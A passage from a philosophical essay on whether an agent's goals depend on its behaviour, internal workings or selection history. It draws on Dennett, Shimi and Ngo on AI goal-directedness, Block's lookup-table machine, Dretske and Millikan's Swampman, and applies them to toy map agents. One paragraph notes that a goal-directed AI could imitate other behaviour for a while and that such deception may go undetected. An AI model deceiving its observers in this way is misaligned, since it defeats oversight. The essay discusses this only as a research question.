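3. Therefore, systems that behave alike in every situation have the same goals.

Dennett excludes a lectern from the first premise, which might otherwise seem to apply to almost anything. Someone could correctly predict that the lectern won't move by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett excludes it because we already knew what it would do and made up the beliefs and desires to fit.

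The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a different problem. Martians who could calculate the path of every particle in our bodies would not need to treat us as having beliefs, so perhaps our beliefs exist only for observers with limited minds. Dennett replies that the Martians would miss a real pattern. Stockbrokers can order 500 shares of General Motors by moving their fingers or vocal cords in countless ways, with the same effect on the market each time. Someone who predicted only the movements would not see what they had in common.

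Dennett also considers what is inside the system. The same simple thermostat could regulate the water in a tank if someone connected it to different equipment, but anything as versatile as a person needs a complex internal organisation that closely fits its surroundings. He treats it as a separate, empirical question whether the brain contains a distinct state for each belief we attribute to a person.

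### Shimi's argument from safety

The AI safety researcher Adam Shimi defended a similar conclusion in a forum post. His argument was roughly this:

1. We want to know whether an AI system is goal-directed because this helps us predict how safe it is and how well it can compete with other systems.
2. Safety and competitiveness depend only on behaviour.
3. If two systems behaved alike in every environment but differed in goal-directedness, they would be equally safe and competitive despite that difference, so goal-directedness would no longer predict these properties.
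4. Therefore, goal-directedness depends only on behaviour.

Shimi accepted that researchers often have only a system's internal structure, such as its source code, to work from. He thought they should use that structure to calculate how goal-directed the system is, but not to define goal-directedness.

The third step is the weak point. Richard Ngo replied that goal-directedness is only one of the things that affect safety. Anger helps us predict whether someone will hit us, but two equally angry people can differ in how dangerous they are, because one is too tired to fight. People can also act angry without being angry. Another commenter pointed out that goal-directedness is a cause of behaviour, and the same behaviour can have different causes. For example, two rooms can be equally warm when only one has its heating on, but knowing whether the heating is on still helps us predict how warm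 a room will be.

Shimi conceded that his argument probably fails. He still wanted to count systems with the same behaviour as equally goal-directed, but said he had no conclusive argument for doing so.

Ngo also objected to using an infinite table as an example. He doesn't see how anyone could build two generally intelligent systems that always behave alike unless both think in basically the same way. An infinite table might be an exception, but he thinks infinite cases often mislead us about finite ones. Similarly, someone building a rocket needs to know that the engine is longer than a door handle, and it would not help to object that both would have the same length at the speed of light.

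About a year later, Shimi revised his position in *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*. He denies that he is rejecting mental states, and expects knowledge of a system's structure and training to be useful. He still claims that people worry about goal-directed systems because of a certain range of behaviours, and that we need to describe this range better. Even a definition based on structure would have to pick out structures that lead to such behaviours. He says he would be wrong if nobody could describe the range precisely. His revised position is a reasonable research plan, but it no longer implies that agents with the same behaviour must have the same goals.

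One reader asked about deception, since a goal-directed system could imitate almost any behaviour for a while. Shimi replied that the system would eventually have to act towards its goal to achieve it. That may be true of the system's complete behaviour, but an observer sees only part of that behaviour, and Shimi was not sure that we can detect deception.

### A machine that looks up its conversations

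The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that a system can behave exactly as an intelligent being would without being intelligent. His example is a machine built to pass the Turing test, in which a human judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which.

Suppose the test lasts an hour. A typist can produce only a finite number of sequences of sentences in that time. Block imagines programmers who list every sequence that reads as a conversation in which one side replies sensibly. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues this way until the hour is over.

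Block argues that the same method could control a robot. An intelligent being could have eyes that record only pictures made of black and white dots. There are finitely many such pictures, and so finitely many sequences of them in a given time. If the other senses work in a similar way, programmers could store a response to each possible sequence of inputs, much as in the complete table agent. His argument therefore has two premises:

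1. A machine that only looks up stored responses could behave sensibly in every situation it might meet.
2. Such a machine would not be intelligent.
3. Therefore, whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its behaviour.

In defence of the second premise, Block says that all the intelligence in the machine's replies belongs to its programmers. He compares the machine to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. But he thinks the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by accident, without programmers, because it would still only look up responses.

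Block's argument rules out one kind of process, but it does not imply that an intelligent being must think as humans do. He imagines Martians who behave like us but reason by quite different methods, and he would count them as intelligent.

His conclusion is about intelligence, by which he means having thought or reason. The argument is less decisive about goals, because someone might say that a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room warm but deny that it thinks. The complete table agent does not think about dish F, so whether it has the goal of reaching dish F depends on whether having a goal requires thinking about it.

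### A table too large to exist

Block's machine would be impossibly large. He considers an estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe.

A smaller version stores one reply to each possible remark instead of every sensible reply. Only the judge's 50 sentences then multiply the possibilities, so by the same figures the programmers need about 10⁷⁵⁰ conversations, which is still far too many.

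Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. He is criticising a claim about what intelligence is, and a single conceivable exception refutes such a claim even if it is physically impossible. He also suggests ways to make the machine smaller, such as using a simplified English of 850 words or imitating someone who gets bored and stops listening. But he admits that these only postpone the problem, because the number of conversations still multiplies with each remark.

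Dennett responded to an earlier version of the paper by proposing an extra condition for intelligence. The computing resources a system needs to produce sensible responses must not grow exponentially as the task gets longer. Block objects that this condition concerns the process inside the system, so anyone who adopts it has accepted his main point. He also thinks the condition is hard to state correctly, because a version of his machine may qualify if intelligent systems only have to postpone the exponential growth for long enough, while humans may fail to qualify if they have to avoid it completely.

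Dennett's condition would also weaken the argument that all three complete agents have the same goals. If he applied it to goals, the planner could have a goal while the complete table agent had none, even though they act alike. Ngo also thinks we should look inside a system, though he rejects the infinite table that Block's argument needs. Block's and Ngo's positions are compatible, because Block is explaining what intelligence is, while Ngo is asking which examples should shape the concepts we use for real machines.

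Containing a process like planning may not be enough either. Block describes a machine that holds a complete theory of how you think and uses it to work out what you would do. He suspects it would only simulate your thoughts, but admits he has not fully argued for this. On the map, a similar machine could calculate where the planner would go and then go there. It would represent dish F, but as something the planner wants. We might say its own goal was to imitate the planner.

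### Dretske's requirement

The philosopher Fred Dretske held that a mental state explains an action only if it helps to cause the action because of what it represents. Suppose someone glues a photograph of dish F to the back of the table agent's table. The agent now contains a representation of the dish, but the photograph has no effect on what the agent does. If the photograph came loose, jammed a wheel and made the agent turn left, the cause would be the photograph's thickness, not what it shows.

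Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, distinguishes two kinds of cause. A triggering cause comes before its effect and regularly leads to it. A structuring cause is what makes the triggering cause have that effect. For example, the sight of room 1 triggers the want-driven agent's step to room 2, and whatever set the agent up to respond this way is the structuring cause. In Dretske's theory, an internal state can come to control a movement during learning because of the information it carries. Its meaning then partly explains why the agent works as it does.

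The complete table agent fails this requirement for dish F because nothing in it represents the dish. If the complete want-driven agent learned its wants from experience, it can meet the requirement for the next room, since it chooses a door because of the room it expects behind it.

*Content, intention, and explanation* objects that even if Dretske's theory explains individual actions, it has trouble with long sequences of actions that contribute to a goal. The route 2, 3, F is such a sequence. A separate want explains each step in the want-driven agent, while a single representation of dish F helps explain all three steps in the planner. A theory of goals needs to account for this difference as well as for each step.

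### Purposes that come from history

According to the third position, purposes depend on the past. *Functional explanation* summarises Larry Wright's 1973 account, in which a thing has the function of doing something if it is there because it does that, and it does that as a result of being there. For example, the want for room 2 has the function of leading to food if the agent has this want because it leads to food, and gets food as a result of having it.

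These conditions are too easy to meet. Suppose a stone rolls against a door and holds it shut, so nobody can get in to remove the stone. The stone stays there because it holds the door shut, and the door stays shut because the stone is there, but holding doors shut is not the stone's function. The standard version that Buller sets out avoids this by requiring selection. A trait has the function of producing an effect if, at some time in its evolution, selection favoured it over alternatives because it had produced that effect. The philosopher Ruth Millikan defends a theory of this kind.

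If we apply the theory to artificial selection as well, two physically identical agents can have different purposes. Suppose one company keeps the robots that reach the food in dish F by the best route. Another keeps the robots that reach a window in room 3 most quickly, and doesn't care where they go next. Both could end up with a robot that has the same wants as the original want-driven agent. In the first company's robot, the function of the want for room 2 is to get food, while in the second company's robot it is to reach the window. We could learn this from the companies' records but not by testing the robots.

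### Swampman

In 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning destroys his body in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody notices a difference. Davidson thought that Swampman would have no thoughts, because it had never had contact with the things its words seem to be about. It could not recognise his friends, for instance, because it had never met them.

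Millikan had described a similar duplicate in 1984. She also denied that it would have beliefs or intentions, but mainly because it had no evolutionary history. In *On Swampkinds* (1996), she argues from what she calls real kinds, groups whose members are alike for a reason that lets us learn about some by studying others. We can learn about frogs by dissecting one, because frogs inherit copies of their ancestors' genes and natural selection removes many harmful changes.

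Davidson belongs to one real kind with Swampman, because they have the same internal structure, and to another with other humans, because they share a history. Millikan argues that no useful kind contains both Swampman and other humans, so human psychology does not apply to Swampman. Its brain also has no function, so it could not work properly or improperly. In her view, an activity that exists for no purpose is not thinking.

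Many philosophers find this hard to accept. Richmond (2025) describes their objection in *What Really Lives in the Swamp?* Swampman could consider a change of career, weigh the risks against the pay and give thoughtful answers when we asked about it, which looks like planning. Defenders of historical theories reply that they are explaining the representations found in real organisms. Papineau, in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman*, argues that the example is therefore no objection to such theories. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, thinks this reply fails and offers a version of the objection that doesn't need a fictitious creature.

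Richmond agrees that we can't assume Swampman is a real example of something with representations. He proposes using the thought experiment the way neuroscientists use brain damage. If an animal performs a task equally well without a certain brain area, that area probably wasn't contributing to the task. Similarly, we can imagine removing Davidson's history and ask whether psychological explanations of his behaviour would still succeed. If they would, their success doesn't depend on his history.

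If lightning created an exact copy of the planner in room 1, the copy would walk to 2, then 3, then F, or go through room 4 if it knew that the door between rooms 2 and 3 was locked. To predict this, we would need to know its stored map and the values it gives the dishes, but not where they came from. A planner's history would matter if we asked whether it was faulty. If the door between rooms 1 and 2 disappeared from the original planner's map, we could say that the map no longer did what its designer made it to do, but we couldn't judge the copy's map this way because it had no designer.

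### Does the want-driven agent have a goal?

The next table applies the three positions to agents that always behave like the planner. Dretske has a separate row because his theory combines internal structure with a history of learning.

| What goals depend on | Complete table agent | Complete want-driven agent | Chance copy of the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour alone | dish F | dish F | dish F |
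| The process inside | no goal | the next room | dish F |
| Representations shaped by learning (Dretske) | no goal | the next room, if it learned its wants | no goal at first |
| Selection history | dish F, if selection favoured it for getting there | dish F, on the same condition | no goal |

The original want-driven agent is different because it has wants for only one building. When someone locks door 2–3, it waits in room 2. An observer using the intentional stance would predict this better by saying that the agent wants to be in room 2 than that it wants dish F. Its behaviour and its internal process therefore both favour describing it as having a series of short-range goals. On a historical theory, its wants still have the function of leading to dish F if selection produced them because they led to food.

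One could also say that the want-driven agent has no goals at all. Bennett notes in *Folk-Psychological Explanations* that we can replace talk about a thermostat's goal with a description of its switch, which closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70. This single mechanism explains everything the thermostat does, so mentioning a goal adds nothing to the explanation. A single rule also explains the want-driven agent, since it always takes the highest-scoring step in its current room. But this rule compares the rooms that the doors lead to, so a full account of the agent would still mention what it wants next.

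Saying that the agent implicitly has the final goal of reaching dish F would mislead us about what it will do, because its wants stay the same when the food becomes worthless. Some people might still prefer this description, since the agent's designer used the position and value of the dish to calculate those wants. But it suits the complete want-driven agent much better, because that agent's wants change whenever the best route to food changes.

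### Facts and definitions

Some of these disagreements are about facts. Experiments can show whether the agent goes around a locked door, and whether changing a stored value inside it changes its route. Records may show why a company kept the agent. Ngo's objection depends on another factual question, which is whether a finite machine could match a planner across a very wide range of situations without planning.

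People could agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether the complete want-driven agent has dish F as its goal. Millikan discusses an example of such a dispute from the philosopher William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps turning so that its belly always faces him. He has been north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but never behind it. Whether he has gone round the squirrel depends on whether "going round" means being on all four compass sides of it or also getting behind it.

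Humans usually act towards an outcome, represent it and have a history that explains why they can do both, so in ordinary life we don't have to decide which of these makes something a goal. We do have to decide before we can say whether the complete want-driven agent and the chance copy of the planner have goals, because each has only some of these features.

Millikan argues that such a choice is not always arbitrary, because a good scientific term should group things that are alike for a reason. But different sciences need different groups. A biologist who asks whether an organ is working properly needs to know its history, while a neuroscientist who asks how an animal finds its way needs to know the process inside it. We could judge an AI system's safety from its behaviour alone if we knew everything it would ever do. We never know this, so we have to infer its behaviour in new situations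 partly from how it works.
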